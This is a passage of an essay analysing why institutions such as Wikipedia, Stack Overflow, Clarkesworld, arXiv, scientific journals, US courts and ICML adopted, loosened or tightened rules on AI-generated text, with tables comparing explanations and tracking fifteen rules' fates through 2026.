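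If an editor has added 200 passages and each takes 20 minutes to check, checking them all would take about 67 hours, while checking ten to establish a pattern would take a little over three. Mass removal also deletes some sound text, which anyone can restore if they first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it. Edits can be removed this way only if they match the timing and pattern of those that editors have already judged very likely to be generated, and a blocked editor must have had time to appeal.

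In August 2026 editors widened the speedy deletion rule to "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added technical signs that count as proof, though the editor who closed the discussion found the consensus unclear on computer code. On 24 September Wikipedia began warning people who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden formatting data. Newcomers see the warning before they make the edit, when a sentence of explanation may be enough. Stack Overflow's owner had promised its moderators a similar warning in 2023.

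Editors can still be wrongly accused of using AI. In a discussion titled *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were wrongly accused of adding generated text to an article they had mostly written themselves. The editor complained to English Wikipedia's arbitration committee, which summarily dismissed the complaint, and to the Wikimedia Foundation, which rejected it without giving a reason. This is one person's account of a dispute that was still going on.

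## Why institutions acted when they did: five explanations compared

Some institutions made rules about generated text within days of ChatGPT's release, while others took months or, like English Wikipedia, years. All were responding to the same technology, so its arrival can't explain why some moved so much faster than others.

An institution may have acted because it was receiving more text than it could check, because it wanted a person to be accountable for every text, or because a publicized failure had revealed a legal or reputational risk. It may also have copied its peers, or served a group that wanted to protect its authority, income or standing. Each explanation leads to different expectations.

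| Explanation | When a rule should appear | What it should contain | Who should not need one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review capacity | When submissions exceed what people can check | Limits, closures or quick ways to remove text | Institutions that receive a fixed number of texts |
| Accountability | When someone credits or relies on a program, even once | A named person who answers for the text; the tool may stay legal | Institutions whose rules already make a person responsible |
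| Publicised failure | Soon after the news | A remedy for that particular failure | Institutions that can't suffer the same failure |
| Imitation | After a prominent peer acts, and in clusters | Borrowed phrases and reasons | Institutions that have no close peers or trust their own judgement |
| Self-protection | When a group's position is in danger, whether or not readers suffer | Restrictions on others and discretion for the group | Institutions whose influential members gain from the tool |

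### More text than anyone could check

Clarkesworld is the clearest case of an institution that acted because it had run out of review capacity. The magazine already had a rule against generated stories, and only the number submitted had changed when Neil Clarke closed its submission form, so his objection to them can't explain the closure. The explanation also fits the magazines that stayed open, since those with low pay or short reading periods were less affected.

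arXiv made one rule that fits this explanation and one that doesn't. In January 2023, when submissions were growing slowly, it asked authors to report their use of AI, which saved its moderators no work. It capped submissions in October 2026, after the monthly number had almost doubled in two years.

Capacity hardly explains what the journals did. In January 2023, their editors knew of only about four papers that listed an AI as an author. If editors had been preparing for a surge in submissions, they would have looked for ways to accept fewer papers or reject them faster, whereas a disclosure statement gives them one more thing to read. Capacity doesn't explain the schools' reaction either, because each pupil still handed in one essay per assignment.

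### A person to answer for the text

Accountability explains the wording of the journals' rules better than the other explanations. Editors at rival publishers gave the same reason for rejecting AI authors, and most of them let scientists use the tools, which makes sense if all they needed was a person to hold responsible. But accountability doesn't explain Science's ban on generated text, because Holden Thorp and the editors at Springer Nature agreed about authorship that January but disagreed about whether to allow such text.

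The timing is also a problem for this explanation. A scientist had already listed GPT-3 as a co-author in June 2022. A program could not take responsibility for a paper then or seven months later, but the rush of policies came only when many scientists had access to ChatGPT and reporters were asking editors about it.

Rule 11 already made whoever signed a brief responsible for it, so a judge who cared only about accountability did not need a special order on AI. The Fifth Circuit reached roughly that conclusion in 2024. The judges who issued such orders must have had another reason.

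### A failure in the news

Grossman and Brown (2023) describe the first court orders as a response to alarm over *Mata*, which reached the news three days before Judge Starr issued his order.

In Bloomberg Law's *Judges Reflect on GenAI Use One Year After ChatGPT's Debut* (2023), Starr says he began drafting his order before the story appeared, because he had learned at a training conference for judges that chatbots could be biased and might invent facts. When the story came out, he realised that his draft would have let lawyers check ChatGPT's work by asking ChatGPT, so he added the requirement to use traditional sources. The publicised failure therefore explains the most useful part of the order, but not why Starr decided to write one.

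The news is a more likely cause for the judges who followed him, since many of them issued their orders within about two months of it. But only about 2% of federal judges had issued an order by early 2024, and the rest had access to the same news, so publicity doesn't explain why these particular judges acted.

The timing of a rule can suggest the wrong cause. Judge Vaden issued his order on 8 June, less than two weeks after the news about *Mata*, but he was worried about leaks of confidential business information, which had not happened in *Mata*. He told Bloomberg Law that he felt vindicated because companies such as Apple and Samsung had restricted their employees' use of AI. In the months after his order, no lawyer notified him of having used AI. Vaden may have used a moment when lawyers were paying attention to warn them about a different risk.

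### Copying under uncertainty

The best-known theory of imitation comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field grow alike. They identified three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from a government, a funder or anyone else the organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure is the temptation to copy peers that seem successful when nobody knows what to do. Normative pressure comes from professional training and standards, which people take with them from one employer to the next.

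Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, gives the example of WNET, a public television station in New York that was struggling with cuts to its government funding. The station tried not to upset its critics in Washington, and its consultants recommended a top-down structure that made it look like any other broadcaster. Each of these pressures can lead an organization to copy an arrangement whether or not it works well.

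In *Organisation Hochschule unter Druck*, Graceva, Goerke and Breiter tested the theory on university AI policies. They drew a random sample of 88 institutions across Germany's 16 states and found 29 policy documents. They then recorded 169 links, citations and matching passages that connected these documents to other organisations and to software. From these they calculated authority scores, which are high for whatever the policies refer to most. The University of Education in Heidelberg scored 0.29, and the next university scored only 0.11. The Heidelberg institution trains teachers and is not one of Germany's large research universities, but it had published one of the first policies, so acting early seems to have mattered more than prestige.

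Graceva and colleagues conclude that universities imitated the leaders and also reacted to outside pressure. The links are good evidence that people who drafted policies had read Heidelberg's, but weaker evidence of what they copied. ChatGPT itself had the highest score, 0.55, presumably because policies link to the tools they discuss. Agreement between policies is also ambiguous evidence of copying. All 20 that the researchers read closely stated that software couldn't reliably identify generated text, but their drafters could have reached that conclusion independently.

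Many universities also had the same gap in their rules, whatever their neighbours did. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) summarises a study in which Perkins and Roe examined 142 policies and found that existing rules on academic integrity rarely dealt with generative AI. It also summarises a study by Parker and colleagues of 343 universities in five countries. Many of these universities left decisions to instructors, but their reasons and the amount of detail differed by region. The regional differences could mean that universities copied their neighbours, or that laws and customs differ from place to place.

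British universities did not simply follow the most prestigious ones. HEPI's *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026) compares how often the policies of 96 institutions used words about education, such as "learning" and "support", and words about detection, such as "misconduct" and "penalty". The average policy leaned clearly towards education. Policies at older universities outside the Russell Group leaned that way most, even though the Russell Group had published joint principles in July 2023.

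Rules spread slowly after the first few institutions adopted them, which is evidence against imitation as a strong force. Volt's *Higher Ed Grapples With AI's Impact* cites a May 2023 UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities, fewer than 10% of which had a policy or formal guidance on AI. *Generative AI Policies under the Microscope* (2024) covers 64 computer science conferences over two consecutive years, 2024 and 2025 where possible. The number with a rule rose from 18 to 32, so half still had none well after ICML's ban. But an unsure institution may watch its peers for a long time before copying one. Jin (2024), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, notes that many universities began by waiting to see what would happen. Because imitation could explain both fast and slow adoption, it is hard to refute with dates alone.

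Wording is a better test, because an institution that copies a rule is likely to take some of its phrases. At least one journal reprinted COPE's statement on AI authors as its own policy. The early court orders don't show this kind of copying. Judge Baylson's order came a week after Starr's and covered every kind of AI. Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023) points out that this could include software lawyers had used for years to analyse contracts and search documents. If Baylson had worked from Starr's text, he would presumably have kept the word "generative". Judges later borrowed more openly. In 2025 Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo of Texas referred to another judge's order in her own procedures, Law360 reported.

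Counts of journals can make imitation look stronger than it was, because one decision at a publisher's head office can set the policy of hundreds of journals without their editors copying anyone. He and Bu found that journals with an AI policy outnumbered those without one across disciplines and major publishers, but that count doesn't show how many separate decisions were made. The 100 largest publishers put out 28,060 journals between them, and the largest alone has 3,763, according to *Bibliometric Analysis of Publisher and Journal Instructions to Authors on Generative-AI* (2023).

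However, common ownership doesn't always produce a common rule. Stack Overflow, MathOverflow and Server Fault belong to the same network and chose three different rules. Beckert (2010) observes that research in DiMaggio and Powell's tradition has focused more on why organisations converge than on why they diverge.

### Protecting a position

Groups may also tighten rules because a new technology threatens them. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a theory of how people and organisations react to threats, meaning events that seem about to harm their vital interests (Amabile and Conti, 1999). According to Psych Safety's summary, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a threatened organisation takes in less information, leaves decisions to fewer people at the top, and falls back on the response it knows best. Its members unite behind their leaders if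 they blame an outsider and expect to win, but turn against them if they blame the organisation itself or expect to lose.

Staw and his co-authors built this theory from earlier studies, and much of their evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. Their analogy between a person under stress and an organisation under threat is plausible, but they did not test it. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) add that later researchers have often used the theory without keeping to its assumptions.

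The Nebula Awards come closest to a pure case of self-protection. SFWA's members nominate the works, so a flood of submissions could not reach the ballot without their support, and every book would have had a named author responsible for it. Members were still outraged by a rule that admitted partly generated work if the author disclosed it, and the board reversed the rule within a day. Many members sell fiction that competes with generated stories, but they may also believe that a writing prize should go to people who write. Either motive would lead them to oppose the rule, so their opposition isn't evidence of which mattered more.

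A more revealing test is whether rule-makers restrict themselves. Judges required certificates from lawyers but not from one another. New York's 2026 moratorium barred younger pupils from using AI but let their teachers plan lessons with it. Among the 64 computer science conferences, 18 had a rule for authors in the first year but only three had one for reviewers. A year later, 31 had a rule for authors and 11 had one for reviewers.

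This pattern is suggestive, but the conference study mentions two innocent explanations: organisers may not know what reviewers need, and they may instruct reviewers privately. Some institutions also restricted their own reviewers or staff. Science barred reviewers from using AI in November 2023, and New York's first block applied to teachers as well as pupils.

### Where two explanations fit equally well

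At Stack Overflow, capacity and self-protection are hard to separate as explanations, because the moderators' power to remove posts also keeps their workload manageable. The company estimated that generated answers had become rare on the site by June 2023, so moderators concerned only about overload seemingly had little reason to strike over the ban. They could reply that generated answers were rare because they had enforced the ban.

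The instruction of May 2023 reduced the moderators' authority and gave them more work, so they had reason to resist it under either explanation. A change that reduced their authority but cut their work would have helped to show which explanation was right.

In the courts, publicised failure and imitation are also hard to separate as explanations. A judge who issued an order in June 2023 could have read about both *Mata* and Starr's order. The differences in wording suggest that judges did not copy each other's texts, but a judge could still have borrowed the idea of an order and written the text alone. Among the journals, accountability overlaps with DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure. Editors belonged to the same associations and had learned the same definition of an author, so they could have made the same argument within days without following one another.

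None of the five explanations accounts for Wikipedia's delay. They help to show why people wanted a rule, but how soon a rule was adopted depended heavily on how many people had to agree. Wikipedia's editors had seen invented references, a flood of drafts and other sites' bans well before they adopted their own, but they needed consensus. Clarke could close Clarkesworld's submission form by himself, and the moderators on Stack Overflow one weekend could agree among themselves. A federal judge can also issue a standing order without colleagues' consent. Judges had long used such orders for other matters, and Barker (2024) surveyed those of 603 district judges across all 94 federal districts. The Fifth Circuit asked for comments first and did not adopt a rule.

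### Panic, or time to learn

Critics of the early bans most often say they were driven by panic, and David Banks said much the same of his own department's block in New York. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, took a kinder view, telling Bloomberg Law that businesses, universities and courts had all made "an attempt to sort of freeze frame" while the public learned how inaccurate the tools could be.

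According to the theory of Staw and his co-authors, a panicking institution would stop taking in information and leave the decision to a few people. Stack Overflow's moderators did decide in a small group, but they called the ban temporary and opened it to discussion. The University of Hong Kong ran a trial with its staff, and Science's editors watched how scientists reacted. The charge of panic is more plausible for New York because it announced neither an end date nor a plan to gather evidence, though its staff later consulted teachers and technology companies.

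Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that Staw and his co-authors thought a rigid response could be useful, although the term has since become pejorative. Familiar responses may work well when circumstances change gradually, but they make matters worse when the change is so radical that past experience no longer applies. In December 2022 nobody could be sure which kind of change ChatGPT would bring.

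The British scholar David Collingridge made the best argument for acting early. In 1980 he described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can still steer it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his warning that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives one reason for the dilemma, which is that many effects appear only as people put the technology into products and use it widely. Collingridge's advice included keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

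A temporary ban seems to follow that advice. Schools and magazines could not control OpenAI, but they could decide what to let in, and keeping AI out early was easier than removing it later. By 2026 New York had to switch off AI features in dozens of products that its schools were already using.

But an institution can reverse a permission as well as a ban. As an invented example, suppose a tool is equally likely to bring a school 10 units of benefit or 10 units of harm a month, and the school will find out which after four months. During those months, both permitting and banning the tool have an expected value of zero, so banning it is no better than permitting it. If the possible harm is 30 units a month instead, permitting the tool has an expected net harm of 10 units a month, or 40 over the four months, so the ban is better.

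That advantage can disappear if the ban delays the school in learning whether the tool is beneficial. Suppose this now takes 12 months because fewer teachers have tried the tool. A school that had permitted it would have known after four months and, if the tool was beneficial, would have gained 10 units in each of the next eight months. An even chance of gaining those 80 units has an expected value of 40 units, which equals what the ban saved.

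A ban therefore gives an institution useful time if the possible harm is worse than the lost benefit and if people keep learning while it lasts. Stack Overflow had a strong case on the first condition, because a flood of wrong answers could drive away volunteers who might never return, while programmers who wanted ChatGPT's answer could still ask ChatGPT. Clarkesworld closed submissions for only a few weeks and used the time to change its software. The case for New York's block was weaker on both conditions, because the block did not reach pupils' homes and the department published no measurements of learning.

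Some of the court orders were easy to reverse. Starr told Bloomberg Law in 2023 that he expected his to last only a limited time. Judge Fuentes withdrew his after almost a year because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

However, a temporary rule can have lasting effects on particular people. When Clarke closed his form, honest writers lost a few weeks. A wrongful suspension by Stack Overflow's moderators, or a misconduct finding under Science's first rule, could have harmed a programmer or scientist even after the rule changed. When an institution needs more time and can't reliably identify generated text, a short closure that inconveniences everyone may be safer than a ban that punishes the people it suspects.

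## Which rules were kept, loosened or tightened

Several rules that critics called panicky in early 2023 were gone within a year. Others are still in force, and two school districts that relaxed their bans have since adopted stricter ones. The table shows what happened to fifteen of the best-known rules from the two years after ChatGPT's release.

A rule counts as kept if the institution still forbids or requires essentially the same thing, and as tightened if it now forbids or requires more. It counts as loosened if the institution now permits what it once forbade, even if only on conditions. It counts as withdrawn if the institution dropped it without replacing it with anything similar. Proposals that failed count as never adopted.

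| Date | Who decided | Stated ground | Kind of rule | Evidence needed for a sanction | End date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 | Los Angeles school district | Academic honesty | Ban (blocked site) | None; a filter | After an assessment | Tightened, after a looser period |
| 5 Dec 2022 | Stack Overflow's moderators | Too few correct answers | Ban | Moderator's belief; since Aug 2023, one strong sign or several weak ones | "Temporary", no date | Kept |
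| 3 Jan 2023 | New York City education department | Learning, safety, accuracy | Ban (blocked site) | None; a filter | None | Tightened, after withdrawal in May 2023 |
| Jan 2023 | ICML's organisers | Unsettled originality and ownership | Ban | A significant concern, then the plagiarism procedure | 2023 conference only | Loosened |
| 26 Jan 2023 | Science's editor | Originality, human attention | Ban | Not stated | None | Loosened |
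| 31 Jan 2023 | arXiv | Authors' responsibility | Disclosure rule | Not stated; "incontrovertible evidence" since May 2026 | None | Tightened |
| 13 Feb 2023 | COPE | Accountability | No AI authors; disclosure rule | Left to journals | None | Kept |
| Feb 2023 | University of Hong Kong | Plagiarism; no long-term policy yet | Ban without written permission | Teacher's suspicion, then a discussion or extra exam | "Temporary", no date | Loosened |
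| 20 Feb 2023 | Clarkesworld's editor | Too many generated stories | Temporary closure | None | Within about a month | Withdrawn |
| 29 May 2023 | Stack Exchange, the company | False accusations, bias | Limit on enforcing bans | The user's own admission | None | Withdrawn |
| 30 May 2023 | Judge Starr | Invented material, bias | Certification rule | A missing certificate | None | Kept |
| 8 June 2023 | Judge Fuentes | Lawyers' responsibility | Disclosure rule | Not stated | None | Withdrawn |
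| 21 Nov 2023 | Fifth Circuit | Accuracy of filings | Certification rule | A false certificate | None | Never adopted |
| 2023 | Eastern District of Texas | The tools' mistakes | Warning to verify | An unchecked filing | None | Tightened |
| From 2023 | Wikipedia's editors | Invented sources, libel, copyright | Draft policy | None agreed | None | Never adopted |

The institutions tightened four of the fifteen rules, kept three, loosened three and withdrew three, and two proposals failed.

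Some of these labels are debatable. The table counts Stack Overflow's ban as kept because the company's instruction changed only the standard of proof and lasted about ten weeks, but *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) says the site's owner overturned the ban in 2023. The latest record of Judge Starr's certificate is from 2025. Wikipedia's draft failed, but its editors passed a different ban in March 2026, so counting institutions instead of texts would put five in the tightened group.

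These counts can't be treated as rates, because the sample consists of rules that reporters and researchers wrote about, and a dramatic reversal attracts more attention than an unchanged rule on a publisher's website. COPE's single row also represents a great many journals. If each had its own row, disclosure rules would far outnumber all the others in the table.

### Which features went with lasting

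Rules based on the tools' errors lasted in this sample, although they might have been expected to go first as the tools improved. Stack Overflow's ban and Judge Starr's certificate requirement both appear to be still in place, and the Eastern District of Texas has widened its warning. Invented citations kept turning up in court even as the models got better.

Rules based on human responsibility had mixed results. COPE kept its rule and arXiv added penalties to its own version, but Judge Fuentes dropped his order. Human responsibility can also make a special rule for AI unnecessary, which is roughly what the Fifth Circuit concluded.

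The three loosened rules also all came from people who said they were not ready to decide, and a ban justified by uncertainty becomes harder to defend as time passes. ICML's organisers listed questions they could not answer, and the University of Hong Kong had no long-term policy. Science's editors had argued in early 2023 that it was "prudent to wait until we have more clarity", according to Times Higher Education.

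Those three bans also covered text that people wrote elsewhere, and none came with a reliable way of recognising it. Whether a rule could be enforced did not always determine whether it lasted. COPE's disclosure rule cannot be enforced and hardly any authors obey it, but it survives because a journal can leave it on its website with almost no effort. Clarkesworld's closure worked perfectly but ended within weeks, as its editor had intended.

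The outcomes correspond more closely to whether the people who do the checking supported each rule. Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike to defend their ban, and Scholtz and colleagues report that the notice announcing the ban got the highest score ever recorded on the network's discussion forum. The same moderators opposed the company's instruction of May 2023, which was no longer in force by the end of the summer. At arXiv, the number of submissions held back for review has risen even faster than the rejection rate, which puts "a major strain" on staff and volunteers, its scientific director told CERN Courier. arXiv has tightened its rules as that strain has increased.

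This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in several rows the same person made the rule and checked it. Judge Fuentes withdrew his own order, so his case is hardly an independent test of whether support for a rule matters. The Stack Exchange dispute is the only case where the people who made a rule were in conflict with the people who had to apply it.

### Rules that were meant to be temporary

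Five of the fifteen rules came with some sign that they were temporary. ICML's ban, Hong Kong's ban and Clarkesworld's closure ended in 2023. Los Angeles relaxed its block and then adopted a broader one, and Stack Overflow kept its ban but dropped the word "temporary". Some rules without any such sign ended about as quickly. New York's first block lasted four months, Science's ban less than ten months and Judge Fuentes's order almost a year.

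Legislatures have more experience with this problem. A sunset clause gives a law an expiry date, so it lapses unless the legislature renews it. Renewal can become routine, as it did with Britain's income tax, which Parliament brought back for three years in 1842 and has renewed ever since. The US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. But an expiry date, unlike the label "temporary", means that somebody has to argue for the rule again. Three provisions in the same family of surveillance powers lapsed in 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another extension.

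Of the institutional rules in the table, only ICML's had a fixed time limit, and the organisers let authors use language models afterwards. One case can't show that the limit caused the change. The limit did at least spare the organisers from having to decide what an open-ended "temporary" meant, as Stack Overflow's moderators had to.

### Whether Stack Overflow's ban still has a basis

Stack Overflow's ban is the hardest case, because its first premise, that ChatGPT was right too rarely, was a factual claim that could expire.

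Recent tests of how well models answer programming questions mostly cover older models. On *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a set of factual questions about computing, OpenAI's o3 averaged 61.2, against 46.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) tested a range of models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 15 questions about code. Most scored over 60%, but the models rarely gave a completely correct answer. They averaged 63.7% on questions about how a software library behaves and 55.0% on questions about how a particular project behaves.

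These results suggest that the premise was still reasonable for many models in 2025. They can't show that it holds in December 2026, because the leading models are now much better at programming. The premise probably no longer holds for routine questions put to the best models. But the ban covers every model, and moderators can't tell whether an answer came from the best one or from a weak, free one.

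The questions that still reach Stack Overflow also differ from programming questions in general, because most people who get a good answer from a chatbot have no reason to post. Suppose a chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 40 people with wrong answers then go to Stack Overflow, along with 10 who got a right answer but didn't trust it. The chatbot is right about 10 of the 50 questions the site receives, so its accuracy is 95% overall but only 20% on the site.

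The numbers are invented, and not everyone tries a chatbot first. But *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) gives another reason to expect a gap. It tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real Stack Overflow questions, and attributed much of their success to their having probably seen the questions and answers in training. Models don't have that advantage on questions nobody has answered yet. Researchers could test for the gap by running current models on the site's newest questions and having experts grade the results. According to KIberblick, the site had 1,019 new questions in August 2026, so a team could grade a decent sample in a few weeks.

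If the premise no longer holds, the ban needs another justification, and the most obvious candidate is the time it takes to check answers. Better models don't remove the need for this work. If moderators spend 10 minutes checking each of 100 generated answers, the work takes 1,000 minutes. If half the answers are wrong, they find an error every 20 minutes on average. If only five are wrong, they find one every 200 minutes. An unchecked answer then does the site less harm, but each error takes ten times as long to find.

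Once answers are accurate enough, it makes sense to stop checking all of them and let readers report mistakes. Stack Overflow may be closer to that point now, because it gets so few new questions that people have fewer to flood with generated answers. But they can still post generated answers to millions of old questions, and the site's most experienced contributors have been leaving. The difficulty of checking answers is also as good a reason to limit how many people can post as it is to ban generated ones, and a limit would still allow answers from a programmer who had tested every line.

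The company has tried a third arrangement on some of its smaller sites. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes an experiment in which a program drafted answers that stayed hidden until a user with enough reputation points had checked and edited them. The process still relies on volunteers. The first responses on the network's forum were largely negative.

Attribution is a weaker ground than it appears. The help page's complaint that models cite sources badly is another claim about errors, and it may also become outdated. A more lasting objection is that the people whose work the models learned from may go uncredited. Stack Overflow's licence requires anyone who reuses an answer to credit its author, but a chatbot may reproduce the substance of an answer without naming anybody. Scholtz and colleagues analysed 81 influential posts about the company's AI plans, and where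 credit came up, 98% of the reactions were negative. Those posts came from committed users responding to commercial deals, so they are better evidence of why contributors resent the models than of what readers need.

The help page's argument about the site's purpose, that people can ask a chatbot themselves, gets stronger as chatbots improve and spread. KIberblick adds that a Stack Overflow answer is public and comes with objections and notes about which software version it applies to, while an AI agent's answer stays in one person's chat history. Model developers also have an interest in keeping human and generated text apart. DevClass cites a Rice University paper which found that models trained repeatedly on generated data, without enough fresh human data, get progressively worse.

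But the value of a public record is also a reason against the ban. A programmer who spends an hour with an AI agent fixing a strange build error, and tests the fix, has something worth recording. Stack Overflow will accept it only if she writes it up herself, and she may not bother. A ban based on the site's purpose is defensible if enough people still want answers from other people, but that is no longer obvious now that so few ask questions there.

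### "First bans, then acceptance"

By the end of 2023, four of the table's six bans on using ChatGPT or its text had ended. New York, Hong Kong and Science had reversed theirs, and ICML's had expired. The common summary of these years, that institutions banned ChatGPT and then learned to accept it, was fair at that point.

Three years later, the summary fits only three of the six. Stack Overflow never accepted generated answers. The two American school districts banned ChatGPT, then allowed it, then imposed restrictions that cover far more software. Other institutions began with looser rules, or none, and became stricter. arXiv first required disclosure and now suspends authors who fail to check a model's output. Wikipedia's editors spent three years without a general rule before they banned generated article text. The Nebula Awards replaced disclosure with a ban within a day.

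An institution can tighten its rules and still accept chatbots. arXiv still lets scientists use a chatbot, and its cap of two papers a month applies equally to those who write without one. Wikipedia's rule, however, restricts writing with a chatbot. A count of "tightened" rules therefore mixes institutions that turned against generated text with those that tolerate it but want less of it, or want someone to have read it.

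ICML has loosened its rules on language models but tightened those on submitting many papers. Its 2026 call for papers lets authors use language models for writing and research if they take full responsibility for the result, and encourages but does not require them to explain notable uses. To discourage what it calls "thinly sliced contributions", ICML now treats all of an author's papers at the same conference as prior work when it judges whether each one is new. Anyone with four or more submissions must also agree to review.

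ICML's rules for reviewers are stricter than its rules for authors, who in 2026 could have a model draft a paper's introduction. The reviewer rules are also less improvised than the 2023 ban. ICML's *LLM Policy* drew on two surveys of the field in November 2025 and set up two tracks, one that forbids reviewers to use a model and one that permits some uses. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference rejected 497 papers in March 2026, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers linked to those papers had broken the rules they had agreed to follow when reviewing other people's work.
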